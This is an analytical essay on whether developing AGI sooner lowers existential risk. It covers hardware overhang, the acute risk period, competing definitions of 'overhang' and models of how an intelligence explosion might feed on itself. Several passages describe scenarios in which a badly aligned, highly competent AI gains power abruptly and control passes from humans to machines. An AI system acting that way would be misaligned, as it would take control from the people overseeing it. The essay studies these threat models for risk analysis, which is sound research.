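# Whether building AGI sooner reduces risk: hardware overhang and the acute risk period

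## Background: take-off, computing power and two kinds of risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Many people who study AGI, and some who are trying to build it, think it could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. People who accept this danger usually conclude that AGI should come later, or never, because delay gives researchers more time to learn how to make it safe. A smaller number conclude that the world would be safer if AGI came sooner.

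People close to the technology hold this position, even though bringing a danger closer leaves less time to prepare for it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says the company will "operate as if these risks are existential", while explaining how it means to build AGI anyway. Sam Altman, its chief executive, added that many at the company thought the safest future was one in which AGI arrives soon and then improves slowly. He thought early arrival would make coordination easier and would probably slow the later stages, "due to less of a compute overhang". *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in full.

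### The two arguments

The overhang argument starts from the premise that chips get cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone knows how to write the software for an AGI. If the software comes early, the first AGI will need nearly the largest computer its builders can afford, and they will have little computing power left to run more copies or faster ones. If the software comes late, the world will already have enough hardware to run a great many copies, so AGI could gain power abruptly and leave people little time to notice and correct mistakes.

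The reference page *Hardware overhang* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calls that late situation a hardware overhang. The term means that the hardware for many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. The argument goes back at least to a 2010 conference talk by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, which Sandberg summarises in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

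The acute-risk argument holds that humanity is in an "acute risk period" as long as some company or government could build an AGI that causes an existential catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. A careful project could end that period by building an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to do so. Each year of delay gives someone careless another chance to build AGI first, so the careful project should succeed as early as it safely can.

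The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, set out the picture behind this in a fundraising appeal, as background to its alignment work (MIRI, 2017). The conclusion about speed is an inference from that picture. In the appeal, MIRI asked for money for safety research and for care in choosing how to build AGI.

### AGI, alignment and existential risk

Definitions of AGI differ in how high they set the bar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, defines AGI in its glossary as a system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". OpenAI sets a higher bar, describing AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". The difference matters for any claim about what happens after AGI arrives, because some developments that would come after AGI on the report's definition would come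 before it on OpenAI's. A superintelligence would be more advanced than either definition requires, with capabilities far beyond those of any human.

An AI system is aligned if it tends to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report* doesn't specify whose intentions these are, and they could be those of the developer, the user or society as a whole. Anyone who wants to end the acute risk period with an aligned AGI has to decide this, because a system aligned with one project's intentions will carry out that project's plan even if the plan is unwise. Alignment is also separate from competence. People fear a badly aligned system because it may still be highly competent.

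Existential risks include more than extinction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher most closely associated with the term, told UnHerd that it covers any way in which "the human story could end prematurely". He included humanity being permanently stuck in a far worse condition, such as a worldwide surveillance state that no one could overthrow. By this definition, a plan that prevented extinction by creating a permanent tyranny would not prevent an existential catastrophe.

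### Computing power and take-off

Compute is short for computing power, measured in operations or chips. Training compute is used to build a model by running data through it until it has learned what its developers want. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time someone uses it. The same chips can often do both, so a developer that has just trained a model may already have enough chips to run many copies of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months and that each copy of the finished model needs 100 chips to run. On the day training ends, the developer can use those chips to run 1,000 copies.

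Developers can use spare hardware to run more copies of a system, or to give a single copy more compute while it works on a problem. The second approach, called inference-time scaling, lets the system solve harder problems. Sandberg similarly supposed in 2010 that an AI with more hardware might run faster, think better or exist in more copies.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as researchers find better methods. If a new method halves the compute that one copy needs, the developer in the example can run 2,000 copies without buying more chips. A software improvement can quickly take effect on every compatible chip a developer owns, whereas new chips arrive in batches.

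Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A hard take-off lasts days to months, a soft one years or decades. The case for a hard take-off rests on a feedback loop in which an AGI does AI research, which is cognitive work, and the better AI that results does it faster. OpenAI expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if the first went slowly. Others doubt that the loop is so strong. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the idea of self-improving systems quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. If Thorstad is right, spare hardware would contribute less to an intelligence explosion, although adding thousands of human-level workers in a week would still be a shock.

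The speed of take-off differs from the timeline, which is the time remaining until AGI. Altman treated them as two axes, with four combinations of soon or late and slow or fast. Any combination could occur in principle. According to the overhang argument, however, the axes are linked. Sandberg put this strongly, saying he found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

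### State risk and transition risk

State risk accumulates for as long as someone stays in a given condition. Transition risk, which Bostrom also calls step risk, comes once, from moving out of one condition into another. A patient with serious heart disease faces both. Each day without treatment carries a small chance of a fatal attack, and that risk accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a larger chance of death, but only once, and brings years of better health if it succeeds. Bostrom (2026) gives this example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and considers it a better analogy for building superintelligence than Russian roulette.

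Only one of these risks creates a general reason to hurry. If a condition carries a yearly chance *h* of catastrophe, the chance of getting through *T* years of it is (1 − *h*)^*T*. At 1% a year, the accumulated risk is about 10% after ten years and about 40% after fifty, so leaving the condition sooner reduces the total risk. The danger of an operation, by contrast, doesn't depend on when it happens unless something else changes in the meantime. A better surgeon might become available, which is a reason to wait, or the patient might weaken, which is a reason to operate sooner.

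EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, draws this consequence and names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk. That classification alone gives no reason to build AGI sooner. The overhang argument adds one, which is that the transition becomes more dangerous with time because hardware keeps accumulating. The acute-risk argument is that launching an AGI is a transition for the project that does it, but everyone else lives in a state where any of a dozen projects might launch one, and the risk of that state grows by the year.

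Both considerations must be weighed against the progress that safety researchers make while AGI is still some way off, and the outcome depends on the size of each effect. In his earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, which was a large part of why he thought fast progress in hardware undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, notes from an online reading group on the book, reports that view along with a reader's doubts about it.

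### Four ways of speeding up

"Building AGI sooner" can describe quite different activities. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, separates progress in software, chip technology and chip production. For the question of timing, it helps to group the two kinds of chip progress together, since both increase the supply of compute. People can also speed up deployment and spending on existing chips, so it helps to include those too.

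The overhang argument most directly supports more research on software, because such research can bring AGI forward without adding to the world's stock of chips. Sandberg drew that conclusion himself, though he expected it to be very hard to act on, because if the obstacles in software were easy to remove, somebody would have removed them. Better algorithms also let existing chips do more, which works against reducing the overhang. Whether the acute-risk argument supports such research depends on who gets the results, since a published method speeds up careless projects as well as the careful one.

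Spending more on existing chips now leaves less room for a sudden increase in compute later. A developer that has spent little so far can perhaps multiply its compute tenfold in the month when a crucial algorithm is discovered, but one already spending close to its limit cannot. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz list a sudden rise in the capital available for compute as one possible cause of a future jump in its supply. Buying chips also benefits rivals less than any other way of going faster. Rivals can't use a chip that is in the careful project's data centre, so the purchase can lengthen the project's lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest competitor.

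Making more or better chips may well bring AGI closer, but it also adds to the stock of hardware that creates the danger of an overhang. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips, as a possible precaution. When Altman set out to raise money for chip manufacturing, critics saw a contradiction. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes this argument at length, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked why anyone worried about an overhang would want to accelerate chip-making. On the overhang argument alone, the critics have the stronger case. The acute-risk argument supports the plan only if the extra chips go mainly to the careful project, because chips sold on the open market help every buyer.

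Earlier deployment means putting systems to use sooner after developers have built them. OpenAI defended releasing a series of weaker models on the ground that people and institutions would learn to cope while the stakes were still low. Earlier deployment doesn't require AGI itself to come sooner, but releases can have that effect by attracting money and competitors. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that ChatGPT had shortened timelines in this way and made coordination worse. In the acute-risk argument, an aligned AGI must be deployed to end the acute risk period.

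A person can want one of these to go fast and another to go slowly. Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends, for many of the cases he considers, moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Policies that reach AGI on the same date can also differ. Another LessWrong commenter contrasted ten years of continuous work ending in AGI with a ten-year halt followed by a quick build. The first includes far more progress in algorithms and experience with intermediate systems.

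### Less risk, or benefits sooner

Another argument for speed doesn't depend on making AGI safer. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save many people alive now. He supposes that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it immediately carries a probability *x* that everyone dies, doing so still raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

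This is a claim about how much danger the benefits would justify if only the interests of people already alive count, and it doesn't imply that a launch would be safe. Someone who also gives weight to future generations may reach a very different threshold, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction in a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he explains that he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk but left that for future work.

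The overhang and acute-risk arguments are about the probability that humanity survives. If AGI would cure no one and make no one richer, the case for early benefits, including Bostrom's calculation, would lose its point, but these two arguments would be as strong or weak as before. Some apparent benefits still belong with the risk arguments. Bostrom also suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent wars or counter new bioweapons, which would lower existential risk from other sources.

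In practice, people mix arguments from benefits with arguments from risk. OpenAI rejected a permanent halt partly because it considered the upside of AGI so great, while Altman prefers short timelines with a slow take-off to reduce risk. Several LessWrong readers suspected that the safety argument was a rationalisation of what the company wanted to do anyway. A commercial motive is a good reason to check the argument's premises closely, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

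## What "overhang" means

People who write about the timing of AGI use "overhang" in at least five senses. It can mean spare chips, better algorithms that nobody has found, or customers who haven't learned to use the products they pay for. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a delay creates an overhang. Nobody can check Altman's claim that building AGI soon would leave "less of a compute overhang" until the word has a definite meaning.

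### Hardware that exists before the software

Shulman and Sandberg's argument that a late AGI would gain power abruptly relies on AI Impacts' sense of "overhang", in which the hardware comes before the software. AI Impacts counts any hardware that people could divert to running AI, including hardware already in use, such as a data centre that is streaming films or training weaker models.

An example with invented numbers shows how large such an overhang could be. A developer that has trained a model on 100,000 chips, and needs 10 chips for each running copy, can run 10,000 copies at once. If the software instead arrives ten years later, and performance per dollar doubles every two years, then after five doublings a cluster of the same price does 2^5 = 32 times as much work and can run 320,000 copies. At that rate, a delay of *T* years multiplies the number of copies by 2^(*T*/2).

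Only the factor of 32 comes from the delay. The first 10,000 copies exist because training a model takes far more hardware than running it, which would also be true of an early AGI. The calculation assumes that the late model is no bigger than the early one. If its builders use the extra performance for a larger model, they can run fewer copies, though each will probably be more capable.

A reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 AI Impacts post by Zach Stein-Perlman, did the same calculation for GPT-4. The reader guessed that OpenAI had trained it on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about 8, so the training chips could run 1,250 copies. The reader also estimated that a model three times larger takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. If so, each tripling in model size triples the number of copies that the training cluster can run, even if chips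 never improve. These are rough guesses about one model, but they suggest that the invented ratio isn't outlandish.

### Room for improvement after the first AGI

The first AGI may use its hardware inefficiently. If AI-assisted researchers could soon find a much better design, AI could become far more capable without more chips. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post that urges people to stop using the term, called this a "post-AGI compute overhang", meaning the gap between the intelligence of the first AGI and that of a more efficient design with the same training compute.

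The commenter thought a sooner AGI would clearly leave less overhang of this kind, and wondered whether Altman had meant that. But the size of this overhang depends on why AGI comes sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project reaches AGI when its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms equals 1,000, and that the highest possible efficiency is 100. A project that gets there early through clever research might use 20 units of hardware at an efficiency of 50, so its algorithms can improve only twofold. A project that gets there early by spending heavily might use 200 units of hardware at an efficiency of 5, so its algorithms can still improve twentyfold. Heavy spending on chips therefore leaves less room to add hardware suddenly, but it may leave more room to improve the software.

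Some readers take this to be what Bostrom meant by "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence*, since he used the term when discussing how fast take-off would be. His other writing suggests that he meant the same thing as AI Impacts. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), which he wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, describes a "computing overhang" as "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" on which people could run human-level AIs. The article lists recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, as a separate reason why control might pass suddenly from humans to machines. Better algorithms found by the first AGI would count as recursive self-improvement.

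Summaries of the book also support this reading, though less decisively. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expected faster hardware progress to produce more hardware overhang. That fits AI Impacts' sense, but it would also fit the commenter's, because builders with plentiful chips can reach AGI with poor algorithms. *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, is more helpful because it lists algorithms and hardware separately among the things that might improve quickly. Under hardware, it describes a project growing by orders of magnitude simply by buying more. It also lists content, because a new AI might improve quickly by reading what people have already written. Participants called this a "content overhang", which is another use of the word.

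*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum post, describes Bostrom's hardware overhang as a rapid increase in the hardware available to one promising AI. Its main objection is that developers would not have left that hardware unused. This objection concerns how much room a developer has to expand, which needs a separate definition.

### How quickly laboratories could scale up

In the AI Impacts post, Stein-Perlman defines overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, if a laboratory's largest training run used 10^26 operations and it could do one with 10^28 within a few months, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

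This matters only if the larger run produces a correspondingly better model, which Stein-Perlman doesn't take for granted. He asks whether a laboratory that attempted a run of 10^28 operations straight away would waste most of the extra compute. He thinks a laboratory that had done a run of 10^27 a year earlier would do better, but he doesn't know by how much.

This kind of overhang concerns training a model, while the calculation about copies concerns running a finished one. Training overhang can exist long before anyone knows how to build AGI. It also depends on what each laboratory can do, so a laboratory that already trains the largest models it can afford has no overhang, even if chips are plentiful worldwide. Stein-Perlman devised the definition to assess limits on training, and he lists four considerations that affect whether such a limit would lead to a jump later.

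### Algorithms that nobody has found yet

An algorithmic overhang is the extra capability that existing hardware would yield if researchers found better methods within their reach. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Computing Overhang* describes the same thing under another name, as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. With AGI, one copy would then need only a small fraction of the easily available hardware.

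The entry's example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This shows how much software can contribute, but it is a poor example of an overhang because the gain from algorithms was spread over fifteen years. That is roughly a doubling every year on average, which people can adapt to more easily than a single leap. The idea of an algorithmic overhang is alarming because a few insights might deliver much of the gain at once.

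The commenter who described a post-AGI overhang also described a "pre-AGI" one, in which researchers find an algorithm that suffices for AGI before laboratories have scaled training as far as they can. Such an overhang could already exist if current methods would suffice with less effort than a Manhattan Project, or if they fall short but researchers have a realistic chance of finding major new insights. Human researchers find the better algorithm in this case, and it leads to AGI, whereas in a post-AGI overhang AGI already exists and helps to find it.

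"Algorithmic overhang" is a confusing name. *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* uses it to mean that hardware has got ahead of algorithms, but a post it links to, by Steven Byrnes, calls the same situation a "hardware overhang". A reader pointed this out to the blogger and thought that either name could be justified, but not both. The reader suggested "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" as a name nobody could misread, and the blogger adopted it in reply.

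### Capability that people don't use yet

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, used the word differently in an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He said the world is in "a massive product overhang", because people have barely begun to learn what existing models can do for them. He expected that if developers stopped training new models, existing ones would keep producing growth, and users would still be finding better ways to work with them ten years later. When asked for evidence, he pointed to the wide use of coding systems and to his own experience of how long it takes to learn to use the models.

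OpenAI calls much the same thing a "capability overhang". *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, one of OpenAI's paid plans, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much model reasoning as the median user. OpenAI concedes that this comparison doesn't measure the most the tools could do.

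OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) instead defines the overhang by the value that people and businesses get from AI. The two definitions can give different results, since someone may use a tool constantly and gain little from it. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that people talk about such a gap to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. If he is right, part of the supposed overhang is capability that customers have little reason to want.

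An overhang in this sense can make a pause easier to defend. Irving mentioned the product overhang to explain why a pause would cost less than people fear, since the economy could keep growing on existing models. In Stein-Perlman's sense, an overhang is a reason to worry about what happens when a pause ends. A writer who calls a pause acceptable "because of the overhang" and one who calls it dangerous for the same reason may therefore mean different things by the word.

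### How one delay affects different overhangs

Suppose that AGI comes five years late because researchers are slow to find a crucial idea, and that the leading laboratories meanwhile train the largest models they can afford. If the computing performance a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, during the delay. The hardware overhang in AI Impacts' sense is therefore about 5.7 times as large as it would have been without the delay. The overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense doesn't change, because the laboratories train at their limit throughout.

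Now suppose a law causes the delay by capping training runs at their present size while chip-makers carry on as before. The hardware overhang grows by the same factor of 5.7, but this time the laboratories could also make their training runs 5.7 times larger on the same budgets when the law lapsed, provided they could get the chips quickly. That adds about 0.75 orders of magnitude to the overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense. The product overhang might well shrink, since people would have five years to catch up with models that were improving more slowly.

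AI models would probably still improve under a cap on compute, because the cap doesn't stop research on algorithms. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training, the main phase of training a language model, falls about threefold each year. Over five years, that is a 243-fold reduction (3^5). If the trend continued under the cap, a laboratory limited to 10^26 operations could after five years train a model that would have taken more than 10^28 at the start. That part of the rise in capability would happen while the cap was in place rather than after it was lifted.

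The trend probably wouldn't continue at full speed. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. Under a cap, researchers might find such methods but see little benefit from them until the cap ended and they had more compute. The cap would then have added to the algorithmic overhang as well as to the room for larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers the opposite policy, limiting work on algorithms but not compute, and takes the same pattern as moderate evidence that that policy would fail.

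### The proposal to drop the term

*Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023 or earlier) reports that researchers had recently used several different definitions of the term, and that the author's friends also gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this definition as useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, so whether the statement is true depends on which algorithms one imagines. It recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time.

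A poll of friends is weak evidence, but the replies under the post support the complaint. One commenter listed seven things they used the word for, including the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage make a breakthrough and the difference between the compute needed to train a model and to run it. Another thought the post dismissed the most common answer too quickly. If AGI might be only one or a few easily found insights away on modest hardware, that possibility matters for strategy even though nobody can measure it well.

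For readers who insist on a standard definition, the post offers one close to Stein-Perlman's: the more that laboratories could enlarge their biggest training runs at short notice, the greater the compute overhang. This definition would suit debates about pauses, but it would leave out what worried Shulman and Sandberg. If every laboratory were already training at its limit, there would be no overhang under this definition, even if existing chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies of an AGI as soon as someone found the software.

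## The argument that a later AGI means a harder take-off

The argument that AGI becomes more dangerous the later it comes began as a criticism of a popular forecast. According to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), several prominent AI researchers had made versions of this forecast. They expected computers more powerful than a human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and expected someone to write the software for human-level AI within about twenty years after that. They concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

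Critics usually dispute the step from cheap hardware to software, since someone can own a fast computer without knowing how to program an AI. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that faster computers had improved chess programs, text processing and computer vision, but that better software had often produced bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights. If so, hiring more people wouldn't help much. Ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand do in ten, because many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.

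### Early and gradual, late and sharp

If hardware is the limit, somebody builds AGI almost as soon as an affordable computer can run it, and its builders then have to wait for more or better chips to make it more powerful. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, estimates that computing power has historically grown about 60% a year, doubling roughly every eighteen months. An intelligence explosion limited to that pace at first would give people years to respond.

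If software is what limits progress toward AGI, a hardware overhang will already exist when somebody finds the missing insight. Salamon (2011), writing from the institute that later became MIRI, pointed out that the first human-level AI might then think far faster than a person from the start, because software can move to faster hardware while a human brain runs at a fixed rate.

Shulman and Sandberg also expected an early arrival to be more predictable. When hardware is the limit, anyone can use the trend in chips to estimate when a large enough computer will exist, but insights follow no such trend. Sandberg worried about a breakthrough that came after decades of disappointment, when most societies had stopped expecting one. Developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and whoever had it first would stand to gain so much that they might well cut corners on safety.

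He suggested that researchers could avoid this problem without solving AI by working faster on brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. He expected emulation to need a lot of hardware but less insight into how thinking works, so it might arrive while hardware was still scarce. If the neuroscience turned out to be the hard part, though, hardware would accumulate in the meantime, and emulation would arrive with its own overhang.

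### Altman's version, and the premises behind it

Altman gave his version of the argument in the statement that OpenAI published on 24 February 2023. He added that a slower take-off would leave more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe and for society to adapt, whereas Sandberg had mentioned only the corresponding drawbacks of a fast one. Altman didn't explain why an early AGI would meet less of a compute overhang, and this was less obvious in 2023 than it had been in 2010. Laboratories were improving their models largely by spending more on training, and they could still spend much more, so the builders of an AGI that arrived in 2024 could still have bought many more chips.

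Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Hardware gets cheaper and more plentiful whether or not AI software improves.
2. The date of AGI depends on when somebody finds the software.
3. The more hardware there is when AGI arrives, the faster and larger the jump in AI capability that follows.
4. A faster and larger jump is more dangerous.
5. This extra danger outweighs whatever people would gain by waiting.
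6. People can bring AGI forward without adding to the stock of hardware.

Together, the six premises imply that building AGI sooner reduces risk, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is false. Premise 6, for example, fails for anyone who speeds up AI by making more chips, as Altman later set out to do. Premises 4 and 5 involve a trade-off between a slower transition and extra years of safety research, and someone could accept the other premises and still prefer the extra years.

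Premise 2 is only partly true of current AI development. Tom Davidson, who studied take-off speeds at the funder Open Philanthropy, guessed in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. Most of the rest came from more compute. By the figures Davidson cited, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If hardware also helps determine when AGI arrives, some of its growth makes AGI arrive sooner, and less of it builds up beforehand. An overhang can still form, but it will be smaller than in Sandberg's purely software-limited case.

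Premise 3 is that a later AGI means a harder take-off. This could be true even if an early AGI also took off quickly, so the size of the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to hurry. Bringing AGI forward by years would be a poor trade if it only lengthened the take-off from one week to three.

### What extra hardware buys

Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence would be proportional to its hardware. This is reasonable for the number of copies, since twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, but it may not hold for how intelligent each copy is. CITP's blog tests the assumption with chess programs, whose ratings rose roughly linearly while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If general intelligence behaves like a chess rating, the 32-fold hardware growth in the earlier ten-year delay example would add five equal steps to an AI's ability, one for each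 doubling, rather than multiplying it by 32.

However, the chess rating scale makes the gain look smaller than it is. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one anywhere on the scale, so a program whose rating rises linearly has exponentially improving odds against an opponent whose rating stays the same. The odds are the better measure for people worried about a take-off, because their concern is AI competing with humans, whose abilities stay roughly the same.

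Spare hardware also has to be able to run the new software. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post that tries to quantify the idea using chess programs, makes this point with the example of processors with large amounts of memory, without which some algorithms may not run at all. If AGI depends on some similar technology that is new at the time, most of the world's older chips will be useless for it, and the overhang will be small until factories have made enough of the new ones. A ten-year delay would then add only whatever suitable hardware people happened to build in those years.

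### Thresholds and efficiency gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that AGI would be extremely dangerous and reject the overhang argument entirely. Their first objection, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (2025), is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was slow for the people living through it but quick by evolutionary standards, and industrialisation was quicker still. Other animals had no time to adapt to either. An AI might likewise cross a threshold and change the world abruptly even if its builders were already using every chip they could get.

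The analogy shows that gradual changes in brains can have abrupt consequences for everyone else, but not where the next threshold is, or whether there is one. If there is one, plentiful hardware could make it more dangerous. Builders who can add only 60% more compute each year will approach the threshold in small steps, and the last system below it may give them some warning, whereas builders who can suddenly add 32 times as much may go from well below it to well above it in a single step. So thresholds are a good reason to doubt that an early AGI would be gentle, but they don't show that a late one would be no worse.

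Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the first AGI could find ways to get much more out of its hardware. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and before long there could be a thousand AIs, all smarter than people and thinking thousands of times faster. As evidence that there is room for such gains, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about 100 watts.

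That comparison exaggerates the gap for a single AI, because a data centre can run many copies at once. It also shows only that efficient intelligence is possible, not that an AGI could quickly work out how to build it. Better chip designs would have no effect until somebody manufactured the chips. The fast version of this scenario therefore depends on how quickly AI can improve algorithms.

### The surplus left over from training

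With present methods, training an AGI would take a much larger computer than running it. In 2010 it was natural to suppose that the first AGI would need a huge computer to run. Yudkowsky and Soares raise another objection, which is that the end of training leaves a surplus of chips however early AGI arrives.

In a toy calculation, Davidson estimated that the chips used to train an AGI could perform 40 million forward passes per second, where each pass is one run of a model to produce a word or part of a word. If one pass did as much as a person does in one second of thinking, this would be like having 40 million researchers, when a leading laboratory then had a few hundred. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar order of magnitude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They think one leading developer's current compute could sustain the equivalent of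 at least several million top researchers, provided that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

Defenders of the overhang argument can best reply by pointing to that proviso, because the first AGI may have to think for a very long time to match a person. Davidson considered an AI that needs a thousand passes to equal one second of human work, which would still leave 40,000 of the 40 million researchers. If it needed a million passes, only 40 would remain, fewer than the laboratory already employs. Such an AGI would be short of hardware despite the training surplus, as Shulman and Sandberg expected an early AGI to be.

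Davidson answered that developers will eventually have systems that match an expert in a few passes, and that labour will then be abundant. He is probably right, but people would have the time in between to prepare. An early arrival would have been fairly gradual if it took five years to go from an expensive AGI to a cheap one, but not if it took five months.

A larger stock of hardware also makes the surplus larger. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay raised the number of copies from 10,000 to 320,000. The objection therefore doesn't refute premise 3 as a comparison, but it does make the premise much less reassuring. Whether 10,000 copies would already be enough for a hard take-off depends on what they could accomplish in AI research.

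### Whether software can feed on itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace through software alone. This would be the worst case for the claim that an early AGI would take off slowly, because a shortage of chips would no longer hold it back.

Davidson gave an example of how such a loop could speed up or slow down. One AGI writes three research papers in three months, and the findings double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can now run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AGIs finish it in two months, so progress is speeding up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress is slowing down. Progress slows when each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

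The same example shows what extra hardware would do, if each further doubling gets harder at the same rate. In the runaway case, the doublings take three months, two months, then a month and ten days, and so on, and together they take nine months, however many there are. If the builders start with enough hardware for 32 AGIs, the doublings happen 32 times faster and finish in about nine days. A real process would stop when it reached some physical limit. But nine months is already a hard take-off, so building AGI early would only have made a hard take-off somewhat slower.

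Extra hardware matters more in the fading case. A single AGI completes two doublings in the first year and nearly a third, making its software between four and eight times as efficient. If there are 32 AGIs at the start, they complete thirteen doublings in that year, a gain of about 8,000-fold. Progress still slows eventually, but only after a burst that would look like an explosion to anyone living through it. These figures don't account for duplicated work or the need for experiments, so they are far too high for a real laboratory. Even so, they suggest that an overhang matters most when software improvement can't quite sustain itself.

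### How strong the feedback is

Economists measure the strength of this loop by the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In Davidson's example, long-run *r* is about 2.4 in the runaway case and about 0.7 in the fading one.

It is unclear from the evidence which side of the line *r* falls on. In 2023 Davidson reported that for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the second doubling of efficiency had taken slightly less than twice the effort of the first. That puts *r* just on the runaway side, but the data were very noisy and image recognition may be a poor guide to AGI. Chan and colleagues cite later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after AI had taken over all AI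 research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about eighteen months.

These estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection matters for the overhang argument because spare hardware supplies more copies without making any of them more capable.

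Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute can do on the tasks AI can perform, from capability, which is the share of tasks AI can perform at all. Progress runs away only if both of these returns are above 1:

*r*_E = λη/β and *r*_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks only humans can do by μ%. Finally, σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. When σ is low, the few tasks AI can't do limit overall research progress.

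Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 and efficiency returns at 1.07. The efficiency estimate is only just above 1, so it barely favours an explosion, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Software progress becomes explosive in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs from their plausible ranges. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

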